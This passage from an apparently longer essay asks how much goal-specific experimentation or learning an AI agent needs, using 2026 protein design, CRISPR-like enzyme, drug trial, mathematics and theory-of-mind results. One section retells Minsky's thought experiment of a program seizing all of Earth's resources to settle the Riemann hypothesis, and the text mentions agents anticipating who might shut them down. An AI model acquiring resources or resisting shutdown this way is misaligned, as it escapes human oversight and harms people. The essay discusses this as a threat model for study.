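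Running more copies of an experiment also helps with rare events. If pumps fail at a constant rate, watching 1,000 pumps for a year reveals as much about that rate as watching one pump for 1,000 years. But if they fail because they wear out, testing new pumps for a year reveals little about how they will perform in their twentieth year. Slow diseases pose the same problem. McCarty points out that Alzheimer's develops over decades and aging takes a whole lifetime. Adding patients to a study can help it detect smaller effects, but it doesn't speed up either process.

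An agent can sometimes replace an experiment with a simulation if it knows the relevant laws and has enough computation. If it doesn't know which of two hypotheses is true, it can simulate both and find the experiment that would best tell them apart. But the simulations can't show which is true, because they only work out the consequences of what the agent put into them. Biologists want to build a virtual cell that could replace many laboratory tests, but McCarty argues that they first need experiments to learn how real cells work. When he wrote, nobody could reliably predict whether the bacterium *E. coli* would make a working protein from a given plant gene.

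Smaller or faster-growing systems can save time too. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in good conditions, so a single cell can become a billion in about 10 hours. The salt-marsh bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* divides every 9.4 minutes and would need less than 5 hours. Human cells divide about once a day and would need a month. Researchers who only want to copy some DNA can switch to the faster bacterium, but this usually isn't an option for those studying how human cells behave. McCarty warns that we can't always learn much about one biological scale from experiments at another.

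An experiment that should be quick can take months to get right. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical from a rubber gasket was spoiling a reaction. A faster thinker might have suspected the gasket sooner, but someone would still have had to test it, which takes some of the manual skill of a good laboratory worker.

### What fifty years of measured proteins made possible

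Protein structure prediction is the best evidence that an AI can sometimes use existing data in place of new experiments. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, and finding one shape in the laboratory could take months or years. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them. It learned from roughly 170,000 structures that researchers had already measured. The Protein Data Bank, the main public archive of these structures, held seven of them when it opened in 1971.

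AlphaFold made many later experiments unnecessary because biologists had already spent about fifty years running earlier ones. It could apply those results to new proteins because all proteins obey the same physics and related proteins usually have similar shapes. For many proteins, the existing data determined the shape, although no person could work it out. It would have been wrong in 2015 to insist that each new shape would need its own experiment, which is a good reason to be careful about declaring any question underdetermined.

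AI systems now use models of this kind to design proteins. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes a 2026 project in which two versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, designed binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, as many drugs do. In one mode, Anthropic gave Claude up to 12,500 hours of computing on advanced chips over a 48-hour session. Claude chose where on each target to bind, ran existing design and folding programs, and selected the candidates. It produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets, and between 22 and 35 percent of the designs bound.

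Protein engineers used to spend months designing a binder from scratch for each target. Outside companies still need weeks to test the designs physically, so testing now takes up most of the time, but many designs can be tested at once. If each design independently had a 22 percent chance of binding, ten designs would include at least one success about 92 percent of the time. Real designs for the same target are not independent, since a target that is hard for one design to bind may be hard for all of them, but parallel testing still makes up for much of the inaccuracy in predicting which designs will bind.

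Adaptyv Bio, one of the companies that tested the binders, describes a loop in which an AI model uses design software and an automated laboratory, then learns from the results. Such a laboratory can work through the night and start each round as soon as the last one ends. AI can also shorten the analysis. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude analyzed a contract laboratory's raw files in two tests, taking 23 and 19 minutes, and its results matched the laboratory's own. But neither automation nor faster analysis makes cells grow faster or reactions finish sooner. Anthropic notes that most recent discoveries made with AI have been in areas such as mathematics, where checking an answer is relatively fast.

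### An enzyme whose job nobody knows

A discovery that Anthropic announced on September 23, 2026 shows how far an AI can get with existing data before it needs laboratory experiments. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the search covered a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins and ran for 21.5 hours, in 949 agent sessions, without human input. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

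One agent was reading raw DNA from viruses that infect bacteria when it noticed a repeating pattern next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists adapted for editing genes, but lacked the genes that normally accompany it.

Laboratory tests then showed that the repeats give rise to a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8 percent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. But the team had not yet shown that the enzyme was active, or that it worked on those RNAs. The few known systems with the same set of features can all cut, copy or paste DNA, so a reasonable first guess is that the new one can too. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) still described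 the function as unknown when Anthropic updated it on October 7, two weeks after the announcement.

After 21.5 hours, an agent that wanted a list of unusual enzymes would have had much of what it needed. An agent that wanted to edit genes with this enzyme would have had a promising candidate, but it would still have needed to run a series of experiments, because only its goal depended on information that wasn't in the database.

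The search may also have had more help than the announcement suggested. A scientist at the University of Copenhagen said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations. The dispute affects how much credit the agents deserve for finding the system, but not the work still needed to learn its function.

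### How long a drug trial takes

In medicine, these experiments can take years. Insilico Medicine found rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, with the help of AI. In September 2026, the company announced that it had given the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial, normally the last large test before approval. The trial's lead investigator expected approval to take three to four years if things went well. Discovering the drug faster would not have shortened that wait.

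Only part of this delay comes from biology. Doctors have to wait to see whether the disease gets worse before they can tell whether the drug works. They also have to recruit patients, and regulators have to review the results. An agent needs the regulators' decision if its goal is for doctors to be able to prescribe rentosertib, but not if it only wants to know whether the drug works. A drug's whole history is a worse guide to the minimum time. R&D World notes that GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity took more than three decades, but those decades included a lot of thinking, fundraising and changing of minds that AI could perhaps shorten.

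### Experiments that other goals would need anyway

An experiment adds to the goal-specific learning an agent must do only if the agent would not have run it for other reasons. Almost any ambitious agent would benefit from better batteries, computer chips and robots. If developing them takes ten years of experiments, that delays a paperclip maximizer about as much as it delays an agent that wants to cure diseases. But an agent that wants to treat lung scarring also needs a trial of the drug rentosertib, which a paperclip maximizer has no obvious reason to run.

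It can be hard to tell in advance which experiments belong in which group. Anthropic's announcement mentions Taq polymerase, an enzyme that works at high temperatures, which researchers found in a bacterium from a Yellowstone hot spring. The enzyme became the basis of PCR, the method laboratories everywhere use to copy DNA. Similarly, the people who measured the first protein structures weren't trying to train an AI. But we remember these examples because they turned out to be useful, and most measurements of obscure bacteria probably never help with anyone else's goal. The examples show that a general world model may contain the results of some odd-looking experiments, but they don't show that it will contain the result a particular goal needs.

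The extra delay also depends on when the extra experiments can start. Suppose most ambitious goals require eight years of experiments, and an unusual goal requires two more years of them. If the extra experiments can run alongside the others, the agent with the unusual goal is ready after eight years, like everyone else. If they depend on the final results of the others, it is ready after ten. If the unusual goal instead requires a 30-year study of aging, the agent will be ready 22 years after everyone else, even if it starts the study on the first day.

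A paid agent would have to wait just as long, so the delay counts only against the claim about general world models. An agent with such a model may be excellent at designing the study, raising money for it and recruiting volunteers, but may have no better than even odds of choosing the right treatment until the results come in.

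## Mathematical and other abstract goals

The definition of pi determines its trillionth digit, and the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, so an agent needs no data about the world to find either answer. Goals like these are the cleanest test of whether a good general reasoner can pursue any goal equally well, because missing data can't explain a failure. If the goal is possible, an agent that fails must lack either computation or reasoning skill.

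It can be hard to tell whether an agent lacks computing power or an idea. Suppose an agent wants the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 10³⁰. Adding them one at a time, at a billion additions per second, would take about 30 trillion years. But the first and last numbers add up to 10³⁰ + 1, as do the second and second-last, and so on, so the total is half of 10³⁰ × (10³⁰ + 1). An agent that hasn't thought of pairing the numbers seems to need a vastly bigger computer, though that idea is all it needs.

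### Goals that take too much computation

Finding more digits of pi is feasible. In 1706, John Machin found the formula

π = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239),

where arctan(x) = x − x³/3 + x⁵/5 − … . Each term of the first series is roughly 25 times smaller than the one before, so it adds about 1.4 correct digits. Modern formulas are much faster, but even this one gives a million digits after about 715,000 terms. An agent that wants more digits needs only time and memory.

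A small change to a goal can make it infeasible. The determinant of a square table of numbers is a sum of products, some with a plus sign and some with a minus sign. The permanent is the same sum with only plus signs. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A standard method finds the determinant of a 100-by-100 table with about 330,000 multiplications. The best methods known for the permanent take about 2ⁿ steps for an n-by-n table, which is about 10³⁰ for a 100-by-100 table.

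For decades, mathematicians couldn't rule out a fast method for computing the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both ruled one out on November 23, 2026. They proved that any method that uses only additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in n. The proven minimum is still far below 2ⁿ, so a better method may exist, but not one nearly as fast as the method for determinants. Two goals that differ only in some minus signs can therefore require vastly different amounts of computation, however intelligent the agent is.

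Inverting a good hash function, which means finding an input that produces a given output, is also infeasible as far as anyone knows. For a 256-bit output, guessing takes about 10⁷⁷ attempts, or some 10⁴⁸ years at 10²¹ attempts per second, but checking a guess takes a tiny fraction of a second. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Maier (2026) notes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that most researchers expect the answer to be no, but that nobody has proved it since the question was posed in 1971. If the answer were yes and the proof supplied a fast enough method for solving such problems, that method could invert hash functions.

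*LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, by the cryptographer JP Aumasson (2026), explains why skill may not help much with this goal. Designers of hash functions try to remove any pattern that would let someone describe the calculation more simply. For example, the hash function BLAKE3 is a long sequence of elementary operations on bits, with no higher-level structure to reason about. Aumasson also predicted that AI language models wouldn't break any established cryptographic scheme. That broader prediction looks much less safe since December 5, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

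The companies didn't name the algorithms, but they said the findings don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards. One of those standards is a signature scheme whose security depends on ordinary hash functions, so those functions are presumably still sound. Still, we should take "infeasible" to mean that no person or machine has found a practical method so far.

### Goals that no algorithm can achieve

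A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. Among the machines with n internal states and two symbols, some eventually stop when started on a blank tape and others run forever. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine that stops. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 2024, an online collaboration proved that BB(5) is 47,176,870. BB(6) is larger than 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on, with fifteen tens in all.

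No program can calculate BB(n) for every n. If one could, it could also determine whether any given machine ever stops by running the machine for BB(n) steps, because a machine that hasn't stopped by then never will. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every machine.

An agent can still learn particular values, as the collaboration did with BB(5). It can also run every machine with n states side by side and record the longest run that has ended so far. The record will eventually reach BB(n), but the agent has no general way to know when it has.

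The same limit applies to equations. The equation y² = x³ − 2 has a solution in whole numbers, x = 3 and y = 5. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every equation of this general kind, whether it has a whole-number solution. In October 2026, an OpenAI model extended this result to solutions in fractions with a 62-page proof (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). An AI can therefore be good enough at mathematics to prove that no AI can achieve certain mathematical goals.

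### Goals that the axioms leave open

Mathematicians prove theorems from axioms, and any set of axioms leaves some statements undecided. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all points on a line. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed between them that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither refute nor prove it.

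No proof or refutation from those axioms exists, so an agent that wants one will fail. An agent may instead want to know whether the hypothesis is true. It could add axioms, but some candidates imply the hypothesis and others contradict it. Philosophers disagree about whether the hypothesis has a definite truth value. If it doesn't, the agent has to decide what it meant by "true", much as the diamond maximizer has to decide whether carbon-14 counts.

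Other undecided statements seem to have a definite answer. Researchers have designed a Turing machine with fewer than 800 states that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms and stops only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but by another of Gödel's theorems the axioms can't prove this. The machine surely either stops or doesn't, but an agent that relies on those axioms alone will never learn which.

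Being paid makes little difference to an agent with these goals. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for an answer to P versus NP since 2000, but the offer gives no information about how to find one. A paid agent would also calculate the same digits of pi, have no better chance of guessing at a hash, and have the same trouble with large busy beaver numbers. The continuum hypothesis is a partial exception, because a paid agent can ask its employer which axioms count. An employer who judges the result can also tell the agent what counts as a paperclip.

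Like the goal of controlling a hash of the universe, the infeasible and impossible goals in this section don't count against strong orthogonality or the claim about general world models. A better test is a goal that some agent could achieve but a good general reasoner might fail at for lack of practice, such as proving a difficult theorem.

### Whether skill at mathematics has to be trained

eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes a case in which general ability seems to have been enough. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI stated that its 2026 result on this question came from a general-purpose reasoning model, which it hadn't trained specifically for mathematics or built to search for proofs. But this doesn't show that the model had little mathematical practice. Developers commonly train reasoning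 models on large numbers of problems with checkable answers, and many of those problems are mathematical.

Experiments that vary the training are more informative. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available models tuned for reasoning on mathematics, science questions, coding, planning and following instructions. For most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains did not transfer to the other fields.

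Huan and colleagues then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Copies that learned to imitate worked solutions often lost some of their general abilities. Others trained by reinforcement learning, writing their own solutions and receiving a reward for correct answers, and these also improved in other fields. So training on the same subject can produce a narrow skill or a broader one, depending on the training method.

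In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) also looked at transfer in the opposite direction. They collected 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six fields: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Models got better at mathematics, code and science even when they practiced on other fields, but they improved much at logic, simulation and tables only when they practiced those fields directly. They linked this to the text that models learn from before this practice, which contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science but much less of the other three.

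This suggests that a general model may already contain much of what mathematics requires, and that almost any kind of practice helps bring it out. It also suggests that less familiar kinds of reasoning take additional learning specific to the goal, even when the model has all the observations it needs. However, both studies used models far weaker than those of late 2026, and stronger models may transfer more.

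### Four thousand problems and one model

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the manuscripts formed 372 groups of results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

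OpenAI reported full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent, by Leech and colleagues' count. Of the results, 42 percent came with a complete computer-checkable proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs, and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Most of the 372 results were general proofs, and only 78 were counterexamples, which an agent might find by searching through cases.

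The release comes close to a direct test of whether competence depends on the goal. One model attempted thousands of mathematical problems, usually with the same small amount of help, and no experiment could have given it anything it lacked. It made progress on about one problem in eleven. It's hard to say what this very uneven record reveals about the model, because people had already failed to solve these problems, and some may be far harder than the rest or have no proof at all. The failures therefore don't show that the model needed special training for the problems it missed.

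The variety of the successes is more telling, because the results covered most broad areas of mathematics and few mathematicians can do research in more than one or two. An earlier OpenAI model had already made advances on ten problems in fields including geometry, group theory and lattice cryptography. OpenAI puts the total cost of finding those solutions at roughly $2,000 in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Probably no one trained these models separately for each problem. Within mathematics, then, a model that is good at many goals seems to need little further learning to pursue another.

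### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Some goals required far more than a prompt. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. The function's zeros, the points where it equals zero, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeros lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis states that they are all on its center line, at 1/2. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes below x differs from a standard estimate by at most roughly the square root of x.

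One of the October papers proved that no zero lies beyond 7/8, which limits the difference to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴, that is about 10²¹, compared with about 10¹² if the full hypothesis holds. OpenAI said this result didn't come from its standard procedure, so it probably took much more computation than the average result.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on November 20. He had worked on it with Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main mathematical library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and that it validly proves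 exactly that statement. Several independent checking programs, written in different languages, also accepted the proof.

The proof required a great deal of human guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between OpenAI's single prompts and Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge directed the search, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to one that might allow two ideas to be combined. Claude contributed an important idea near the end. The proof is therefore good evidence of what an expert and an AI can do together, but weaker evidence that Claude could have reached the same goal alone, since Alpöge may have supplied the judgment about which directions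 were worth months of effort.

### Why cheap checking matters

Mathematics is unusually easy for an agent to practice. A model can attempt a proof in Lean, and a program can check whether it is valid without involving a person. Developers can reward the valid proofs and repeat this millions of times. An agent can't practice treating lung disease this way, because each attempt may take years to judge.

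Checking of this kind used to take much more work, because someone had to translate each argument into a formal language first. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to translate OpenAI's 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The estimate is rough, since it assumes about 40 hours for a textbook page and twenty times as long for a page of research, but even if it is ten times too high, people would have needed more than 13,000 hours.

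Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, the results in mathematics are a poor guide to how AI will do at goals that are hard to check. A plausible explanation for such a gap is that AI can practise more easily on tasks that are easy to check. There are small signs of the gap even within mathematics, where no program can check whether an explanation is clear. The October manuscripts contained hundreds of new results, but OpenAI undertook to improve the citations, exposition and presentation in future releases.

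Even correctness can be hard to judge if a proof is written in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers its attempts at ten research-level problems in February 2026, notes that it's difficult to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. Alpöge's proof is certainly correct, but Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the checks don't explain why it works. The proof satisfies an agent that wanted the Riemann hypothesis proved, but an agent that wanted mathematicians to understand the proof may have years of work left, with no program to measure its progress.

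Quick checking isn't always enough for an agent to learn from practice, either. Anyone can check an attempt to invert a hash function almost instantly, so checking wouldn't limit how often an agent could practice. But in a well-designed hash function, a nearly correct guess produces an output that looks no closer to the target than any other, so the agent would learn nothing from its failures. Research mathematics gives more useful feedback, because a failed attempt can still produce a valid lemma, and a solution to a special case may suggest how to solve the general one.

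Mathematical goals seem to require little goal-specific learning because results are easy to check and partial success is useful. Abstract goals that lack either feature, such as finding a theory that mathematicians will consider deep, may be much harder to learn, even though they also require no observations.

### The machine that wanted to settle the Riemann hypothesis

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* credits the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with a thought experiment in which a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the resources of the Earth to build more powerful computers. The program would do this because it needed computing power, which helps with very many goals, and not out of hostility to people. Its goal would give it no reason to leave any of the planet for us.

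Now that a proof exists, an agent with this goal could download it and run a few checking programs. Dozens of people compiled the whole proof within about a day, so the agent wouldn't need a planet's resources. Producing the proof didn't require them either, since a mathematician with access to Claude did it with a few months of work.

An agent that started before November 2026 couldn't have known this. No computable rule can take a statement's length and give an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. For all anyone knew, the Riemann hypothesis might have been true but unprovable from the standard axioms, so a search for a proof might never have ended. An agent with only this goal would have had a reason to keep acquiring computers until it succeeded.

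Searching for a counterexample by brute force would have been useless in any case, because the hypothesis is true. A machine that did only this could have used up the Earth without settling the question. A user of the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), described a project that used Lean to check the hypothesis up to a height of 10⁸ in the strip. The check took 240,000 hours of processor time and 66 million lines of code, nearly four times as many lines as Alpöge's proof, which covers every height.

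If the agent's goal is to settle the question, it can stop once it has the proof, but if it wants to maximize the probability that its answer is right, it can always run another check in case the earlier ones shared an error. The best checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, but those guarantees assume that set theory is sound. An agent with this second goal could therefore keep building computers to remove a doubt that hardly anyone else would notice.

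P versus NP is the obvious candidate to replace the Riemann hypothesis in the story. It was still open in late November 2026, when Maier described a project with 117 AI agents working on it in public. Mathematicians have also proved that several families of techniques can't resolve it. But Aaronson notes that people had long regarded the new theorem about permanents as a warm-up for P versus NP, so a story based on P versus NP could go out of date just as quickly.

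An open-ended goal would be less vulnerable to progress in mathematics. An agent that wants to know as many busy beaver numbers as possible will never run out of them, although beyond some point more computers will help only if it also finds new axioms it can trust. Bostrom's example of calculating digits of pi indefinitely is simpler, because the agent can look up the formula at the start and then find more digits with every computer it adds.

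## Goals about what people think and feel

An agent that wants a particular person to sign a contract has to predict what that person will do. An agent that wants people to be happy, not just to smile, also has to know what they believe and feel. An agent that wants to create as much pleasure as possible has to know which physical systems can feel anything, because it might be able to build systems unlike any that exist now.

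Anyone can check whether a contract has a signature. Checking whether someone is happy is harder, and nobody knows how to check whether a new kind of machine feels pleasure.

### Predicting what people will do

Psychologists have usually built a separate model for each kind of choice. In 2025, Binz and colleagues released Centaur, a single AI model that predicts many kinds. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) explains that Binz's team further trained Llama 3.1, a general language model, on people's behavior in 160 psychology experiments, including gambling games with unknown odds and tests of short-term memory. Centaur matched human behavior better than the original Llama and existing psychological models did, even on some tasks that weren't in its training data.

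So general text hadn't taught Llama everything about how people choose, but the rest may be easy to add. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a later system, GeCCo, that gives a language model examples in a prompt and has it write a short program to predict people's choices, without any retraining. These programs matched or beat both Centaur and the best models psychologists had written by hand.

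Choices in a laboratory game are much simpler than a decision to sign a contract, which may depend on what the signer fears or has promised someone else. An agent would have to learn those facts after it got the goal. It could often learn them by asking, or by making an offer and seeing what happened.

The other person may also be trying to predict the agent. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested this with a game in which a worker decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that anticipated how its own choices would affect the worker. Over 150 rounds, 67 people averaged about 27 points per round as the worker. The language models scored as follows:

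| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to predict the employer's choice first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested |

GPT-5 and the prompted version of GPT-4.1 did about as well as people, and the others did significantly worse. GPT-5 also did better than 184 people at a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication.

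The extra instruction gave GPT-4.1 no new information about the employer, so the model must already have had most of what it needed and failed to use it. But a higher score doesn't always mean better prediction. Gemini's score rose by more than half when it had to make predictions, even though those predictions were wrong more often than random guesses. Every opponent was an algorithm, so the study shows how well these models handle an adaptive opponent, but they may not predict people equally well.

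### Knowing what someone believes

The standard test of whether a child understands other people's beliefs is a short story. Maxi leaves some chocolate in a blue cupboard, and while he is out, somebody moves it to a green one. A child who understands that Maxi has a false belief will say that Maxi will look for the chocolate in the blue cupboard.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes two early attempts to give such tests to AI. Kosinski used 40 new stories, written by an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis, and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Ullman made small changes to stories that GPT-3.5 could solve. In one story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered as if the label would fool them.

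In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tried similar changes on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They wrote new stories in case the models had seen Ullman's in training. Claude got full marks on ten of the 14 questions. With its reasoning switched off, it got seven points out of ten on the same questions. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes, then corrected itself when asked why.

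Claude scored zero on the other four questions, with or without reasoning, and no model scored above half marks on any of them. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But the flower is presumably on top of the suitcase, where Adu would see it on entering the room.

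De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because they couldn't picture the scene. If so, they lacked knowledge of what someone can see in a room, which is useful for a great many goals. The models may also have recognized a famous puzzle and given its usual answer. The study used only a few stories and models from 2025, so it can't show how common such mistakes are now.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which simple readouts of the internal activity of two small language models could recover both what a character believed and what was true. When the experimenters altered the activity that the readouts relied on, the models' performance on the tests changed. This is good evidence that even small models keep track of the two separately. However, a model that correctly states what someone believes doesn't always act on that knowledge.

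### Happy, and not just smiling

A question about what Maxi believes has a right answer because the story's author decided what Maxi saw. Nobody has an answer key for how a real person feels, and the obvious signs can mislead. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, note that facial expressions alone are a poor guide to someone's emotion. Reviews of many studies have also not found a stable pattern of brain or bodily activity for each emotion. People can even want something without liking it, because wanting and liking depend on partly different brain systems. An agent that judged pleasure by how hard people worked for something could end up giving them things they crave but don't enjoy.

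Such mistakes usually show up somewhere, though. Suppose an agent compliments 100 people and helps another 100 with a problem, and 90 in each group smile. A week later, 20 of the people it complimented and 70 of those it helped say in an anonymous survey that their week went better than usual. The agent has no reason to prefer either policy based on the smiles, but it does based on the survey. An agent that wants people to be happy therefore needs better data than one that only wants smiles. It may have to wait for that data, but it can get it by ordinary means. Whether its goal refers to happiness rather than survey answers is a separate problem about how goals get their meaning.

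### Why a general model would contain psychology

Even a paperclip maximizer, if it works among people, has to hire workers, bargain with suppliers and guess who might try to shut it down. Knowledge of people, like knowledge of physics, is therefore useful for a wide range of goals.

A model that learns from text would pick up a lot of psychology even without a goal, because what people write depends on what they know and want. Vakalis's models missed a hidden coefficient, but using it would have improved their predictions by only a third of a percent. Failing to track what each character knows would surely worsen a model's predictions of the dialogue in a detective novel by much more than that. GeCCo and GPT-4.1 fit this explanation, since a few examples or one extra instruction was enough to bring out abilities the models already had.

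This argument is stronger for what people do than for how they feel. A factory owner needs to know what wage will stop workers from leaving, but not whether they find their lives meaningful. An agent that mined asteroids using only machines would have little reason to learn about people's behavior or their feelings.

### Mary and the color red

Some philosophers have argued that an agent could predict everything people do and still lack some knowledge of their experiences. In 1958, Herbert Feigl imagined a Martian that could predict every word and gesture at a ceremony for the war dead but had never felt compassion or reverence.

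Frank Jackson turned this idea into a famous argument in 1982. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, learning about color vision from a black-and-white screen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* sets out the argument in three steps:

1. Before she leaves the room, Mary has all the physical information about human color vision.
2. There is some information about human color vision that she doesn't have until she leaves.
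3. Therefore, not all information is physical.

"Physical" here covers the light, the eye and the brain, as well as how people behave and what they report when they see colors. The second step depends on the intuition that Mary learns something when she first sees a ripe tomato. In one survey, 82 percent of people agreed that she wouldn't know what it is like to see red while still in the room. But none of them had all the physical information, so they may not be good judges of what someone could work out from it. Daniel Dennett thought Mary could have worked out in advance what red would look like.

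David Lewis accepted that lessons can't teach someone what an experience is like, but denied that the person lacks any information. His 1983 *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* uses the example of Vegemite, a yeast spread. People who taste it for the first time gain the ability to recognize the taste, imagine it and predict whether they would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream.

Lewis compared this to a machine that can store descriptions of patterns and can also make a template of any pattern it sees. Even if the machine has a full description of a pattern it has never seen, it has no template for it. Seeing the pattern gives the machine the ability to recognize it at once, but no new information.

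Critics reply that knowing what an experience is like can't just be an ability. Earl Conee imagined Martha, who has never seen cherry red but knows that it is midway between two shades she has seen. She visualizes colors so well that she could imagine cherry red whenever she liked. Until she does, she seems to have the ability without knowing what the color looks like.

Many philosophers who think that everything is physical disagree with Lewis and hold that Mary does gain knowledge, but of a fact she already knew in another way. Similarly, someone called John could know that John is in Amsterdam without realizing that he himself is John. Jackson later gave up his own conclusion. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he rejects the idea that Mary learns something new about how things are.

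### Producing a feeling without knowing what it is like

If Mary wants somebody else to see red, she can stay in her room and have an assistant show that person a tomato, since she knows what the light will do to the person's eyes and brain. Feigl's Martian could also write good jokes by predicting which ones would make people laugh. So an agent can produce a familiar feeling in people without having had it, whether Jackson's original argument or Lewis's reply is right.

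If Lewis is right, the agent only lacks a shortcut. A cook who has tasted Vegemite can imagine how it would taste with ice cream, but an agent that can't taste has to calculate the answer or try the recipe on volunteers. A real agent doesn't have all of Mary's physical information, so it would probably need volunteers. This adds some goal-specific learning, but food companies already test new products this way.

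The two views differ more about unfamiliar systems. Lewis held that whether a state is pain depends on what causes it, what it causes and what physical state plays that role. An agent that knew this about a machine would have the facts it needed to tell whether the machine was in pain, though it might still have to decide how to apply the word in borderline cases, as the diamond maximizer had to decide about carbon-14. On Jackson's original view, the agent could know all the physical facts about the machine and still not know whether it was in pain. The agent could learn which brain states go with which feelings in people by asking them, if it assumed that people were alike in this respect, but that assumption might not hold for a machine.

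Having feelings of its own wouldn't help the agent much. In another thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marianna also grows up in a black-and-white room. She then sees colored slides and abstract paintings, but nothing that shows her which color the sky is. She now knows what it is like to see blue, but doesn't know that other people have this experience when they look at the sky. Similarly, an agent that felt pleasure would know what it wanted more of without knowing which other systems felt it.

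### What experiments have settled about consciousness

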